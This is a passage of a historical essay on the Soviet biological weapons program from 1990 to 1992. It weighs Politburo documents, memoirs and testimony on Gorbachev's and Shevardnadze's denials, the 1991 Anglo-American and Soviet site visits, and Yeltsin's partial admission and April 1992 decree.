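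On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry tried to soften the official line slightly by sending 15 people a draft Central Committee resolution. The draft proposed exchanging some information on biological weapons with the United States and telling the West that Moscow was investigating the Sverdlovsk accident.

Dmitri Yazov, the defense minister, objected on 10 January, writing that there had been no accident at the compound. Ryabkov and Revin (1991), two Soviet officials responsible for ecology and health, concluded the opposite from military prosecutors' documents and other testimony, and blamed his ministry for the outbreak. According to Hoffman's summary, Yazov also opposed any exchange with the Americans because it would contradict the Soviet Union's claims that it had never had biological weapons. This is good evidence that Yazov knew the claims were false, since an honest exchange could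 not have contradicted them if they were true.

The Foreign Ministry gave way within a day. On 11 January Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, called the draft's language "unfortunate ambiguous wording", and officials struck it out. Two Central Committee staff members, one of them Katayev, then complained that Karpov should never have circulated the draft and had "no right to disclose" information about biological weapons, so they evidently believed there was something to disclose. The complaint also shows that Katayev helped protect the secret, so he did not preserve only papers that made him look good.

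### The May protest and Zaikov's letter

The two ambassadors, Sir Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, took their protest to several officials, including Alexander Bessmertnykh, the first deputy foreign minister. According to Bessmertnykh's detailed notes, they said their governments had information that the Soviet Union had a large, secret biological weapons program. It is unclear from the notes whether he already knew of such a program, but the Foreign Ministry's leadership had heard the charge explicitly by 14 May.

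The May date for the démarche is much better supported than the mid-March date in Leitenberg's 2014 testimony. Bessmertnykh took notes at the meeting, the Soviet leadership reacted the next day, and Christopher Davis recalled that Bush and Thatcher had authorized the protest by April. Leitenberg's own count of Western approaches also begins in May 1990, so "March" is probably a slip.

On 15 May Zaikov sent Gorbachev and the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, a typewritten letter that Gorbachev had requested. Zaikov gave a very selective history of the program and claimed that the Americans were doing similar work. But he wrote that by 1985 the Defense Ministry had "12 recipes and means for using them". The BWC, which forbids both, had been in force for ten years by then. Whatever Gorbachev had known before, he now had a written statement from a Politburo colleague that the military had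 developed biological weapons after the treaty banned them.

Alibek later said that Biopreparat and the military-industrial commission wrote the formal Soviet reply to the démarche, and that he took it to Karpov at the Foreign Ministry. Karpov told him that he knew who Alibek was and what he did, and that "none of what is written here is true". This is Alibek's recollection of a private conversation, though it fits what the January papers suggest about Karpov.

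### What Baker heard from Shevardnadze

James Baker, the US secretary of state, arrived in Moscow the day after Zaikov sent his letter. On 17 May Shevardnadze took him sightseeing at the monastery in Zagorsk, a town that also housed one of the Defense Ministry's three main biological institutes. They rode in Shevardnadze's limousine with two interpreters and no aides. Baker brought up biological weapons and gave him a short paper on what the United States knew. Baker recalled Shevardnadze answering that "he didn't think it could be so, but he would check it out".

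Baker believed Shevardnadze. In Frontline's *James Baker*, an interview from the late 1990s, he said that he had always found Shevardnadze's word good and concluded that the military and the intelligence agencies had not told him about the program. The Soviet documents make this hard to accept. Two days before the drive, Zaikov had addressed his letter to Shevardnadze as well as Gorbachev. On the same day as the letter, according to minutes of the CPSU Politburo (1990), Zaikov, Shevardnadze, Yazov and the head of the KGB had signed a joint note on the position to take in the talks with Baker. Shevardnadze may not have read the letter before the drive, and his ministry certainly did not control the program. But he had far more reason to suspect that the charge was true than he let Baker see.

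Baker also remembered Shevardnadze returning later, "distressed" and "embarrassed", to say that there had been some activity, that it would stop, and that the Americans could inspect the sites. The surviving prepared remarks from August contain no such admission. Shevardnadze may have departed from his script in private, or Baker may have misremembered. Baker called his recollection of the car conversation "vague" and dated the conversation to late 1990 or early 1991. In the same interview he described Boris Yeltsin making a very similar admission in January 1992, and he could have merged the two.

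### Camp David and Moscow, June 1990

Bush raised the matter with Gorbachev himself on 2 June, in a private talk at Camp David during the Washington summit. Thatcher was due in the Soviet Union a few days later. The file list in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Soviet Union (Prime Minister's visit to the Soviet Union, June 1990)* (2016) includes a Foreign Office briefing on biological weapons, dated 1 June, with lines for her to take. On 6 June her adviser Charles Powell included the subject in a long list of topics for her meeting with Gorbachev, along with Lithuania, Germany, Western aid and the nuclear deterrent. The British government has withheld eight documents from this file.

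These papers show what Thatcher planned to say, but most of the evidence for Gorbachev's answers comes from later. Urban reported in 1993 that at summit meetings Gorbachev either flatly denied that his country did offensive research or said that he would look into it. According to Leitenberg, Gorbachev repeatedly denied the program's existence to Bush, Thatcher and Baker. Gorbachev also told the Americans he had heard that they had biological weapons themselves.

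Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen approaches by the two countries' leaders, foreign ministers, ambassadors and other senior officials between May 1990 and July 1991. The approaches continued after the first Western visits to Soviet sites in January 1991. Katayev's papers include a letter that John Major, Thatcher's successor, sent to Gorbachev on 5 April 1991. Porfirenko lists it with an annex on the Soviet biological warfare program. By then Gorbachev could not have thought that the British had accepted his assurances.

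### "We have no biological weapons"

Baker gave Shevardnadze another paper in Paris in July 1990, and Shevardnadze promised to answer it when they met in Siberia on 1 August. A group of officials met in Zaikov's office on 27 and 30 July to write the answer. A draft, *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (1990), and the final talking points, *Biological weapons*, survive.

The central denial is the same in both texts. Shevardnadze was to say that "at the present time" the Soviet Union was doing nothing that would breach the convention, and that "We have no biological weapons." The second claim may have been close to literally true by August 1990. According to Leitenberg, the Soviet military had apparently begun destroying its stockpiles late in 1989, though it is unclear when it finished. The claim about current activity was false. In 1992 the Russian government admitted that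 the offensive program had continued until March of that year. Neither text mentions past activity, which Zaikov had described to Gorbachev and Shevardnadze in May.

The final version adds a passage in which Shevardnadze was to tell Baker that the political leadership had taken "special decisions" on compliance and had instructed the authorities to take "all measures" to ensure it. The drafters may have meant the Central Committee's October 1989 decision to redirect the research toward defense. They presented the passage as evidence of good faith, but it comes closer to an admission than anything else in the document, because a government that had always complied would hardly have needed such measures.

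The rest of the talking points consists of offers:

- visits to any biological facility named in the American paper
- places for American scientists to work at those facilities, starting that same year
- joint research on defense against biological weapons, which the draft did not mention
- a Soviet-American agreement on openness, to be ready before the BWC review conference of September 1991
- a law making it a crime to violate the convention

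The visits were a concession from a government that had refused on-site verification of the BWC until 1986, but they were less risky for Moscow than they looked. The offer covered sites on the American list, and Soviet officials had known since Pasechnik's defection which sites he could identify. Shevardnadze also made the offer a month after the deadline for preparing Biopreparat's facilities for inspectors.

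In his memoirs he came close to admitting that he had lied. He wrote that Baker might have doubted his honesty over "an unpleasant story I do not intend to tell here", and that lying is "always unproductive".

### Why the two governments kept quiet

Bush did not raise Pasechnik's claims at the Malta summit in December 1989, a little over a month after the defection. The Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, a summary of a talk by Hoffman, attributes this to political reasons. There was also a practical reason to wait, since the CIA was still checking the claims in February 1990.

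By May the checking had gone far enough to justify a protest, but the political reasons for discretion had grown. Documents on the Washington summit published by the National Security Archive (2020) describe a crowded agenda of German unification, the Soviet economic crisis, and Moscow's standoff with the Baltic republics that wanted independence. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's file list *Soviet Union (UK/Soviet relations) (Part 17)* (2018) includes a letter of 6 June 1990 from the foreign secretary's office, titled "Support for Mr Gorbachev", which proposed adjusting British policy to his declining influence. Neither government wanted a scandal over germ weapons that Gorbachev's opponents could use against him.

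Protecting Pasechnik was a weaker reason for secrecy, at least toward Moscow, because the KGB knew that he had gone and could guess who was questioning him. Western voters, most legislators, and the other members of the treaty did not know that he had gone.

Private diplomacy gained access to suspect sites, which a decade of public accusations over Sverdlovsk had not. Eleven weeks after the démarche, Shevardnadze offered to let foreigners in, and the first team went in after a long negotiation. But this comparison makes the private approach look more effective than it was, because in the early 1980s the Americans had no witness from inside the program and faced a far more hostile Soviet leadership.

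Because the protests were private, Soviet leaders could lie at very little risk. Washington already listed the Soviet Union every year as a violator of the BWC, so the general charge was public, but the detailed evidence stayed secret. Other members of the treaty could not examine it or add to the pressure, and Gorbachev never had to answer it in public. The private channel also left the reply to the officials with the most to hide. There is no proof that a public charge would have ended the program sooner, and it might have strengthened the hard-liners who tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991. But according to Leitenberg, fifteen private approaches failed to close the program.

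### What did Gorbachev know?

Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that Politburo documents demonstrate "with absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew his country had an illegal offensive program. Hoffman, more cautious, writes that Gorbachev's role before May 1990 is not clear, and that Zaikov's letter shows Gorbachev was told "some details" on 15 May. In the talk the Wilson Center summarized, Hoffman called the program an unexplained "black hole" in Gorbachev's record.

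Much of this disagreement is about dates. The two positions are close for the period after 15 May 1990, and Leitenberg's confidence is justified on the main point. By the time Gorbachev spoke to Bush at Camp David, he had been told in writing that the Soviet military had developed biological weapons after the treaty came into force, so he could not honestly have claimed to know nothing about it.

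The evidence for the earlier years comes from other papers. Leitenberg reports that the Politburo was discussing the program, under the name "Special Problems", by November 1986. Officials proposed destroying the stockpiles and keeping the rest of the program. Anyone who followed such a discussion would have learned that the Soviet Union had stockpiles, which was enough to establish a violation. Gorbachev led the Politburo, so he very probably knew the essentials more than three years before the démarche, but this is an inference from his position and doesn't show how much detail he knew.

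The best defense of Gorbachev is that he may have believed the violation was over. Leitenberg himself says that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo, and Zaikov's letter was misleading in several ways. If Gorbachev thought that the stockpiles were gone and that the research had become defensive, he could have regarded a present-tense denial as true. Baker, who dealt with him often, told Frontline that he did not know whether information had been kept from Gorbachev, but thought it possible.

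This defense weakened each time Western governments gave Gorbachev and his ministers specific information, because he had ample reason to check what his subordinates were telling him. Urban found it hard to believe that Gorbachev had not demanded and received explanations, and some Russian Foreign Ministry officials told Urban that Gorbachev had lied. Gorbachev was losing control of the country and relied on the military and the KGB both for support and for information about the program, so he may have preferred not to find out more.

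The published summary of *The Soviet biological weapons program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) credits Gorbachev with trying to end the program, and adds that Britain and the United States never obtained clear evidence that he succeeded. A leader who wanted to close an illegal program quietly would have had much the same reasons to deny it as one who wanted to keep it.

### How the papers bear on Pasechnik's account

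Zaikov's letter is the strongest documentary support from inside the Soviet leadership for Pasechnik's central charge, that the Soviet Union was secretly developing biological weapons. Zaikov was writing to his own president and had no reason to invent a violation. Because he wanted to minimize the problem, his admissions are more credible than his reassurances. Yazov's objection is also useful evidence because he made it four months before the démarche, so he was not answering a Western accusation based on Pasechnik's evidence.

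The eight papers are of little use for checking Pasechnik's account of the plague research or the size of the program.

According to Leitenberg, researchers gained access to the Central Committee documents in 2006, sixteen years after the démarche and too late to help London and Washington decide whether to believe the Soviet denial. In August 1990 the two governments had Pasechnik's testimony, their own intelligence, and the Soviet foreign minister's flat denial and offer to let them visit the sites.

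## The site visits of 1991

In January 1991 a joint American and British team visited four Biopreparat institutes, and in December a Soviet team visited four sites in the United States. The Western visitors left convinced that their hosts had lied, but they had no proof of a weapons program. The Soviet visitors saw what remained of a program that the Americans had ended more than twenty years earlier. According to Ken Alibek, who took part in both rounds, Biopreparat's chief then told the Kremlin that the American program was still running.

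### How the invitation became a negotiation

In 1990 Gorbachev invited American and British representatives to visit Biopreparat facilities together. The governments first had to agree on which sites the team would visit, the length of the visits, the size of the team, the boundaries of each site, what the visitors could record, and which vaccinations they needed. David Kelly, who listed these points in his chapter for VERTIC, regretted how long the talks took, because they gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up and prepare cover stories. The visitors arrived six months after the July 1990 deadline for getting Biopreparat's facilities ready for inspection.

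Soviet negotiators also won an important concession by persuading the State Department to accept reciprocity at their first meeting, in London in 1990, according to Christopher Davis's testimony to a congressional committee, *The Elephant in the Room* (Davis, 2014). Davis, who had debriefed Pasechnik and led the British half of the January team, blamed this concession for the later deadlock. "Reciprocity is difficult to achieve when the problem is one-sided", he wrote. It is hard to know whether Moscow, which was already asking about Pentagon-funded laboratories, would have opened its institutes without reciprocity.

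The Soviet account of the visits comes mainly from *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), the memoir Alibek wrote with a journalist after he defected. It differs from Kelly's account on who chose the sites. According to Kelly, the four institutes were on the list because Pasechnik knew them well and the West had recent, detailed information about them. Alibek recalled that the Foreign Ministry left the choice to Biopreparat, whose head, General Yuri Kalinin, told him to decide which installations they could "sacrifice". Both accounts may be true, because the West was bound to ask for the institutes Pasechnik could describe, and Moscow had the least to lose by showing them.

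The choice of sites limited what the visitors could learn. Alibek thought the large fermenters at Stepnogorsk and Omutninsk were unmistakable evidence of weapons work, so he preferred institutes that mixed civilian and military research. Pasechnik could have told the West little about the Stepnogorsk and Omutninsk plants. All four sites were research institutes, chosen from the roughly forty facilities that Alibek said Biopreparat controlled. The Defense Ministry's own sites were never available. General Yevstigneyev told Alibek he could show whatever he wanted in Biopreparat, but that no foreigner would get into a military site.

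Alibek sent instructions to the staff of each institute and ordered Obolensk and Koltsovo disinfected on the weekend before the visit. Institute directors stocked up on vodka and cognac. The bus driver had orders not to hurry, because time spent on the road or at lunch left the visitors less time in the laboratories. The visitors could not bring video cameras, and their hosts would take any photographs they wanted.

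Alibek's dates are unreliable. He says fifteen visitors met him in Moscow on Monday 15 January, but that Monday was the 14th. He puts the farewell banquet one day after the Gulf War air campaign began on 17 January. That is too early, because the trip included four two-day visits and Davis remembered it taking two weeks. Alibek's account of what happened at the sites is more trustworthy, because Davis and Kelly described several of the same incidents.

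### The Institute of Immunology near Chekhov

The team went first to the Institute of Immunology at Lyubuchany, near Chekhov, about ninety minutes south of Moscow. Zilinskas lists it among the major offensive facilities of the 1980s, and Kelly wrote that all four institutes worked on creating and improving biological weapons. Alibek, however, described Lyubuchany as a tiny institute that did mostly theoretical and defensive work and had no suspicious germs on hand. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, and the visit could not have settled which was right, because theoretical work leaves little for a visitor to see.

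Davis noticed a guardroom by the front door with weapons on the wall, which he thought was odd for an institute of immunology. The director spent most of the morning describing his research and then served a large lunch, which left only a few hours. On the second day Alibek stopped Davis from using a small tape recorder. Davis protested that the rules forbade only video, and Alibek gave in after an argument that used up more time.

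### Obolensk

The team expected to find work on plague and anthrax at Obolensk, based on what Pasechnik had said. They found a huge site with a modern main building, which held test chambers and production equipment under the highest level of biological containment. Davis told PBS Frontline that the place felt "ominous".

The director, General Nikolai Urakov, told the visitors that they could see whatever they liked, but that anyone who entered certain laboratories might have to spend a couple of weeks in quarantine. According to Kelly, the hosts used quarantine on "spurious" grounds to keep the team out of the plague laboratories and the chambers for testing airborne germs. Alibek, who was on the Soviet side, confirmed this. He wrote that the quarantine rule existed, but that after the weekend's disinfection the visitors could have walked through any of the laboratories without protective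 clothing. The visitors could not have known that, and a two-week quarantine would have ended their trip.

Davis then pointed on a map to a building that contained an explosive test chamber. This worried Alibek, who believed Pasechnik could not have known about the building and so assumed that the map came from satellite photographs. Inside, the lights did not work. When a colleague handed Davis a flashlight, one of the hosts grabbed his hand and would not let go. Davis thought the man had mistaken the flashlight for a secret sampling device. After an argument, the hosts conceded that flashlights were allowed, and Davis saw that the steel around the door was badly dented. When he asked why, the hosts told him that the door had fitted poorly and workmen had hammered it.

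Davis told this story from memory, while Alibek heard it from the scientist who had escorted Davis. Their accounts differ on details. Alibek called the chamber the newest and biggest at Obolensk, while Davis thought some of the chambers he saw were becoming obsolete. But both accounts include the struggle over the flashlight, the dents and the hammers. Alibek added that the scientist had forgotten the prepared answer, which was that the institute did use explosives, but only to study how germs behave in the air so that the army could protect its soldiers.

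That evening Davis told Alibek over dinner that the visitors didn't believe a word of what they were hearing. Alibek professed surprise.

### Koltsovo and the smallpox question

Bad weather on the way to Siberia forced the team's chartered plane to land in Sverdlovsk, the site of the 1979 anthrax leak, and the visitors spent the night in the airport. At Koltsovo, one of them found that somebody had tampered with his luggage.

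Pasechnik had said that the institute there, known as Vector, worked on lethal viruses. Its director, Lev Sandakchiev, began with a lecture on immunology, but the visitors cut him off and asked to see the laboratories. They saw steel fermenters that Alibek admitted were larger than any Western company would use to make vaccines. The hosts also showed Davis a system for modeling how airborne particles move over countryside and towns, which they described as research into pollution from chimneys. Davis accepted that someone could use it for that, but he was sure the institute had built it for weapons work.

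The most serious incident of the trip concerned smallpox. Doctors had eradicated the disease more than a decade earlier, and under an arrangement with the World Health Organization, the Soviet Union was supposed to keep live virus only in Moscow. According to Kelly, technical staff at Koltsovo admitted that they were researching smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. The officials could not properly explain why the virus was there, or why the institute was studying orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in a chamber built for testing airborne germs.

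Davis was probably describing the same incident when he told PBS Frontline about his visit to Buildings 6 and 6A. His hosts mentioned cloning the DNA of a smallpox strain, but when he asked whether they had any smallpox, they said no. The tour then stopped for an hour or more while staff telephoned around the site, presumably to ask their superiors what to say. A laboratory can study pieces of a virus's DNA without keeping the live virus, so the remark about cloning could have been innocent, but the contradictions and the phone calls made it look like an admission.

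Alibek's account of the day leaves out the contradiction, perhaps because he was with another group, but it supports the visitors' suspicion. He wrote that the hosts kept them on the ground floor of one of the main laboratories, while the floors above were for work on smallpox, Ebola and other deadly viruses. When the visitors asked to take air samples and smears, Alibek told them he had no instructions on letting samples leave the country. He offered to request permission if they would wait in Siberia for an answer, and they dropped the request.

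Alibek and Sandakchiev had worried for months that the team would bring equipment that could detect viral DNA. They believed it would find irrefutable evidence of smallpox, and they were relieved to see that the visitors had none. A positive result would have shown that the hosts had lied and had broken the arrangement with the World Health Organization, but they could still have argued that they had not violated the BWC, which does not ban any organism by name.

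### Pasechnik's old institute

The last stop was the Institute of Ultrapure Preparations in Leningrad, which Pasechnik had described in the most detail. A presentation by the University of Maryland (2013) lists the institute's work as peptides and formulations. Alibek expected no trouble there because his people had already removed the evidence of weapons research.

He had forgotten about a large milling machine, which was too heavy to move. When a visitor asked what it was for, the deputy director said it was for milling salt. According to Kelly, the hosts also said that the institute's test chambers, including explosive ones, were for agricultural projects, and they misrepresented its plague research. The agricultural explanation matched the cover story Pasechnik had described, so his former colleagues confirmed part of his account by using it.

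Two weeks after the team left, Biopreparat reported to the Military-Industrial Commission, the government body that coordinated arms production. According to Alibek, Biopreparat claimed a kind of victory because the visitors had seen enough to be suspicious but "could prove nothing".

### The Soviet team in America

Officials met in Moscow in October 1991 to arrange the return visit. The Soviet side asked to see four American sites and none in Britain:

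- the Baker Test Facility at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah
- the army's medical research institute for infectious diseases at Fort Detrick in Maryland
- the National Center for Toxicological Research at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas
- the Salk Institute's laboratory in Swiftwater, Pennsylvania, which made vaccines for the military under a government contract

Fort Detrick, Dugway and Pine Bluff had all been part of the American offensive program before 1969. Before the trip, a military intelligence officer showed the Soviet delegation satellite photographs of the sites and pointed out suspicious structures. Alibek was surprised that nobody had told him about this evidence, and he began to wonder whether Kalinin had been right to preserve the Soviet program. A colleague, Grigory Shcherbakov, also told Alibek that Kalinin had told him to "come back with evidence that the Americans are making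 weapons".

The Soviet delegation landed in Washington on 11 December 1991, two weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved. At Fort Detrick, the officers insisted on seeing a round building that their briefer had identified as a test chamber. It held a pile of gray powder, which the Americans said was salt for icy roads. Colonel Vasiliev of the 15th Directorate, who headed the military group, tasted some and agreed. Eleven months earlier, visitors to Leningrad had been given a much less plausible explanation involving salt and had no comparable way to check it.

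The Soviet team found traces of a weapons program. Kelly lists fermenters, decaying storage bunkers and derelict weapons-filling lines at Pine Bluff; partly dismantled test chambers and a small production capability at Fort Detrick; and working weapons test grids at Dugway. The Soviet side argued from this that the United States had a mothballed capability. Kelly thought this was an obvious attempt to match Western complaints about the Soviet program. Some of the Soviet officers may also have believed the claim, since their own country kept idle production lines ready for war.

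Alibek read the same evidence differently. His memoir says that a group of buildings at Dugway reminded him of Stepnogorsk, but they had no animals or cages, the doors were rusty, and the dozen or so technicians seemed lost in them. At Pine Bluff, he picked up a notebook from a dusty floor and saw that the entries dated from 1973. The old weapons-filling plant there now housed medical research on the immune system, which interested Sandakchiev so much that he kept asking questions. Fort Detrick had two anthrax specialists, while the Soviet program had two thousand by Alibek's count.

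Alibek changed his mind gradually. At Dugway he still thought the Americans might be hiding their work better than he had expected, but by Pine Bluff he was convinced they had stopped it. On the second day there, one of the officers ordered the bus to stop and climbed a water tower to check what it was.

Alibek thought that nothing in the delegation's ten-page report could support a charge against the Americans. Kalinin and Shcherbakov attached a summary claiming that the visit had proved that the Americans had a weapons program. It went to the Kremlin with a recommendation from the 15th Directorate that Russia's offensive research continue. Alibek says that this made him resign from Biopreparat. He is the only source for the summary, and he had reason to present his departure as a matter of principle. However, Kelly independently reports that the Soviet side drew a similar conclusion from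 the visit.

### The belief in a secret American program

Soviet officials had distrusted President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons from the start. According to Alibek, he and his colleagues did not believe it. They noted that the U.S. Army had opened a new medical unit at Fort Detrick, that the unit grew every year, and that veterans of the weapons program had gone to work there. American newspapers and congressional hearings added to their doubts, because some American experts also suspected that secret work continued.

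According to Zilinskas, those who held the belief thought the Americans had closed their government laboratories but moved the banned projects to universities and private companies. He suggests that General Smirnov, who ran the Soviet program, probably used this argument to defend it. Smirnov may have benefited from a 1970 article in an American army journal that speculated about future weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union, publishing such an article almost always signaled official approval, and Soviet readers probably assumed the same was true in America. No visit could refute the theory, because even if inspectors found nothing at Fort Detrick, the work could still be at a company or university they hadn't seen.

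The American double-agent deception that ended in 1971 may have encouraged the belief. It was run partly through Dmitri Polyakov, a general in Soviet military intelligence who secretly worked for the Americans. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether the deception had been "a little too clever". The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, quotes them as calling the operation "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced what Soviet officials already believed.

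Leitenberg's interviews led him to doubt that the false reports affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. He also notes that the Central Committee papers obtained in 2006 never mention the reports, but those papers begin in 1986, so they are weak evidence about a decision made fifteen years earlier. The reports could have influenced the decision, since the Americans were passing them while Soviet leaders were considering the expansion. But Soviet leaders had their own reasons for wanting the program, and the reports could have strengthened a belief without changing the decision.

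By 1991 senior Soviet officials probably knew that the United States had no offensive biological weapons program. According to Leitenberg, Soviet intelligence never found a site in the United States where offensive work could have been going on after 1971. Zilinskas thinks that senior KGB and military intelligence officers would have seen enough raw reporting to know that the Americans had stopped, but that they did not necessarily pass this on. After his trip, Alibek also came to believe that senior officials knew this, and that they had kept claiming otherwise to give people like him a sense of urgency.

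### Why the equipment was not proof

The January visits confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said about the four institutes. They had test chambers of the kind a weapons program would need, and explosions had scarred at least one chamber. Their staff repeated cover stories he had described. None of this proved that the purpose was offensive. A country may lawfully expose animals to airborne germs to test a vaccine, and Fort Detrick had old test chambers too. If Davis's escort at Obolensk had remembered the prepared explanation that the work was meant to protect soldiers, the visitors could not have refuted him on the spot.

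The age of the equipment was stronger evidence. The equipment at Fort Detrick and Pine Bluff dated from before 1969, when such work was legal. The Leningrad institute did not begin work in earnest until 1980, so nobody could explain its chambers as left over from a program that ended before the treaty. They were lawful only if their purpose was defensive. The size of the Soviet effort made that hard to believe, but the treaty does not limit the size of a defensive program.

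The visitors had little chance of finding a "smoking gun", something that made sense only as part of a weapons program, such as a production order, a filled munition, or far more of an agent than any vaccine work could use. Kelly wrote that it was impossible to deal with documents during the visits, that sampling was contentious, and that there was too little time to investigate the main questions on site. The hosts also had more than a year to remove anything incriminating, and any stockpiles or filled weapons would most likely have been at production plants or military sites, which were not on the list.

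The lies were also evidence, in some ways better than the equipment, because people running a harmless laboratory don't usually need to invent a story about hammers. But a lie shows only that someone has something to hide. Davis thought some of the staff feared being personally implicated under international law by information the visitors took home. Others may have been protecting secrets they were entitled to keep, since even a lawful defensive program has some.

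Rapporteurs who already knew the Soviet record wrote the official reports from what the visitors told them. Kelly vouched for the quality of these reports, but they were still classified when he wrote in 2002, so outsiders could not judge the evidence. The visits therefore did little to help the other treaty members, who had only the public denials to rely on.

The visitors had no one to tell them what the rooms had been for or who had ordered the work. Alibek, who showed them around, knew both, and within two years he had defected and was giving the Americans this information.

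## Yeltsin's admission and the Joint Statement of 1992

On 29 January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union dissolved, Boris Yeltsin admitted to the American secretary of state, James Baker, that his country had been violating the BWC. He promised to end the program within a month. In September Russia, the United States and Britain issued the Joint Statement, often called the Trilateral Agreement, which set out how Russia would prove that the program was over. Russia agreed to open its civilian biological sites to visitors, but only to hold further talks about the military sites.

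### What Yeltsin admitted in private and in public

*The First Months of U.S. Relations with the New Russia, 1992* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2023) quotes Baker's memoirs on the January meeting alongside declassified American documents. Baker wrote that Yeltsin told him the Soviet side had deceived the Americans about the program. "It will be dismantled within a month", Yeltsin promised, and international inspectors would then have full access to "the site". Baker later told Frontline that Yeltsin claimed to have learned of the violations only after taking office. Both accounts are Baker's, so neither corroborates the other, but they are consistent with what Yeltsin told President Bush about Sverdlovsk in February.

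The promise suggests that Yeltsin knew very little about the program. It had dozens of facilities, some of them by then in other countries, and nobody could have dismantled it in a month. Leitenberg writes that Yeltsin apparently thought he could abolish it by decree.

In public Yeltsin was much more guarded. The day after he met Baker, Russia and Britain reaffirmed their "strong commitment" to the BWC in a declaration, available from the John Major Archive as *Mr Major's Joint Declaration with the Russian Federation* (1992). The Russian government later said that the offensive program was still running at the time. As late as mid-April, Yeltsin had not said publicly whether Russia had any biological weapons or would destroy them, according to *Yeltsin reaffirms 1972 germ warfare ban* (1992), an Associated Press report in Stars and Stripes.

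It is hard to give a single date for Russia's admission. Leitenberg writes that the United States forced Yeltsin to admit publicly that the program had existed and had continued until March 1992. He links this to Yeltsin taking office in January, but an admission that mentions March must have come later. In September, the State Department's spokesman, Richard Boucher, told reporters that Russian officials had confirmed the program's existence only the week before (Dybvik, 1992, *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program*, US Information Agency). Boucher was evidently counting only formal confirmation by the responsible officials, not what Yeltsin had told Baker. Russia made its admission in stages over about eight months, and was most candid in private in January.

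### The decree of 11 April

The United States had been pressing Russia to reveal the full scope and history of the program by 15 April. On 11 April, Yeltsin signed a decree titled "On ensuring the fulfilment of international commitments in the sphere of biological weapons", and his press secretary made it public a few days later.

The decree followed a confidential report that Yeltsin had commissioned from a retired general, Anatoly Kuntsevich. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Concerned as Russia Balks on Germ Vow*, Kuntsevich reported that the military had illegally developed aerial bombs and rocket warheads to carry germs. So by the spring of 1992 the Russian government knew the violations had gone well beyond laboratory research.

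Accounts of the decree's contents differ. The Los Angeles Times wrote that it halted the work and withdrew the funding. Dybvik wrote that it ended offensive research, dismantled experimental production lines and closed the testing facilities. The Joint Statement summarizes the decree more narrowly, as affirming that Russia had inherited the Soviet Union's obligations under the BWC and declaring programs that violated the treaty illegal. It lists the closures separately. Russian officials had agreed to that wording, so it is probably the best guide to what Yeltsin signed.

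If so, the decree mostly repeated what the treaty already required. It gave Russian officials a domestic rule to obey, but Russia still had no law to enforce it. In September the Russian parliament was only recommending that Yeltsin propose one, two years after Shevardnadze had offered Baker a law making violations a crime. The decree assigned oversight to a presidential committee on chemical and biological disarmament, chaired by the official who publicly doubted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

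### What Russia told the other members of the treaty

Russia also submitted a declaration to the United Nations under rules that BWC members had adopted at their 1991 review conference. Form F of the declaration covered past programs. This was probably where Russia acknowledged the offensive research at Obolensk, Koltsovo and Leningrad and conceded that the work had continued until March 1992.

American officials told the Los Angeles Times in August that the declaration did not adequately explain how the Soviet Union had used Biopreparat as a cover for weapons work, which they considered its most serious omission. They were also still waiting for a detailed description of the program's scope and for evidence that it had ended. Russia had apparently admitted to research at particular institutes without explaining the organization that connected them, so foreign governments couldn't identify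 the program's other sites.

The form was part of the trouble. David Kelly complained in his chapter for VERTIC that it covered only research and development since 1946, which was too little to judge a program's scale or achievements. A government could fill it in without describing its production plants. Kelly wanted states to give a full account of their past programs, in confidence if necessary, so that they could include details too dangerous to publish.

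### Why the officials kept their jobs

Yeltsin promised Bush and John Major, the British prime minister, that he would dismiss the military officials who had run the program. According to Leitenberg, Yeltsin never did, and the men who had advised him in January 1992 to continue the program kept their posts.

The obvious explanation is that Yeltsin feared the army. In late January the American ambassador, Robert Strauss, cabled Washington that the army was the only force in Russia that could remove him. Officers were angry about the loss of the Soviet empire. At a recent conference of almost 5,000 of them, critics had accused the commander of the Commonwealth's joint forces, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, of betraying the army, and he had to leave the room. That summer, American officials suspected that Yeltsin did not fully control the biological program and that military leaders were hiding parts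 of it from him.

Leitenberg is less forgiving, calling Yeltsin "inept and disinterested" on the subject, and thinks he lost interest. Baker's memoirs provide some support for this. At their January meeting Yeltsin spoke at length and without notes about highly technical questions of nuclear arms, so he could master a weapons problem when he cared about it. The two explanations are compatible, since removing the generals would have been risky and Yeltsin had more urgent problems, including a collapsing economy.

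Yeltsin also depended on these men for information. The program had been so secret that few people outside it could have told him what to close. After the September talks, an American official said he wasn't sure that the Russian negotiators knew everything that had happened over twenty years. Officials who did know had little reason to volunteer it, because a full account would have incriminated them.

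The Russian government told the Americans and the British that it had dissolved the Defense Ministry department responsible for the offensive program and created a new one for radiological, biological and chemical defense. The Joint Statement did not bar the new department from employing the old one's staff. On the civilian side, Kelly noted in 2002 that many senior directors of Biopreparat facilities who had taken part in the illegal work were still in their posts. He thought this cast doubt on the government's commitment to ending it.

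### The August démarche and its unnamed source

On 22 August 1992 the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, and the American deputy secretary of state, Lawrence Eagleburger, delivered a démarche to Moscow. Kelly writes that it followed "further defector information" about violations and about the role of the Institute of Ultrapure Preparations, where Pasechnik had worked. Leitenberg refers to "additional defections from the program" before the September talks, but neither writer names the defectors.

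The source was almost certainly someone other than Pasechnik or Alibek. Pasechnik had left in October 1989, so he had no firsthand knowledge of what the institute was doing in 1992. Alibek seems to have reached the United States only after the démarche, and he had worked at Biopreparat's headquarters in Moscow. The likeliest candidate is a third person who had left Russia more recently and knew the St. Petersburg institute, perhaps from having worked there. (Leningrad had gone back to its old name in 1991.)

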